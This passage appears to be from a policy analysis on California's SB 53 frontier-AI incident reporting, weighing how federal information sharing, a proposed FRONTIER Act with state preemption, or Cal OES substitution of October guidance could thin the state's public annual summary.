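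A company can follow these practices without telling the public anything. Hoefer's account describes sharing with the government, not an annual public summary. California's summary could therefore remain more useful to outsiders even if the federal process produced excellent information.

Congress could also limit California's role. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act that combines incident reporting with preemption of state law for three functions. If incident reporting were one of those functions, Cal OES might have few new reports to summarize.

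Even without action by Congress, California could lose reports if Cal OES designated the October guidance as a substitute for its own reporting rules. The guidance covers more kinds of events than SB 53, but it would also need to match the state's other reporting standards, including its deadlines. To keep the summary complete, the Legislature could require any company that switches to send Cal OES a copy of its reports.
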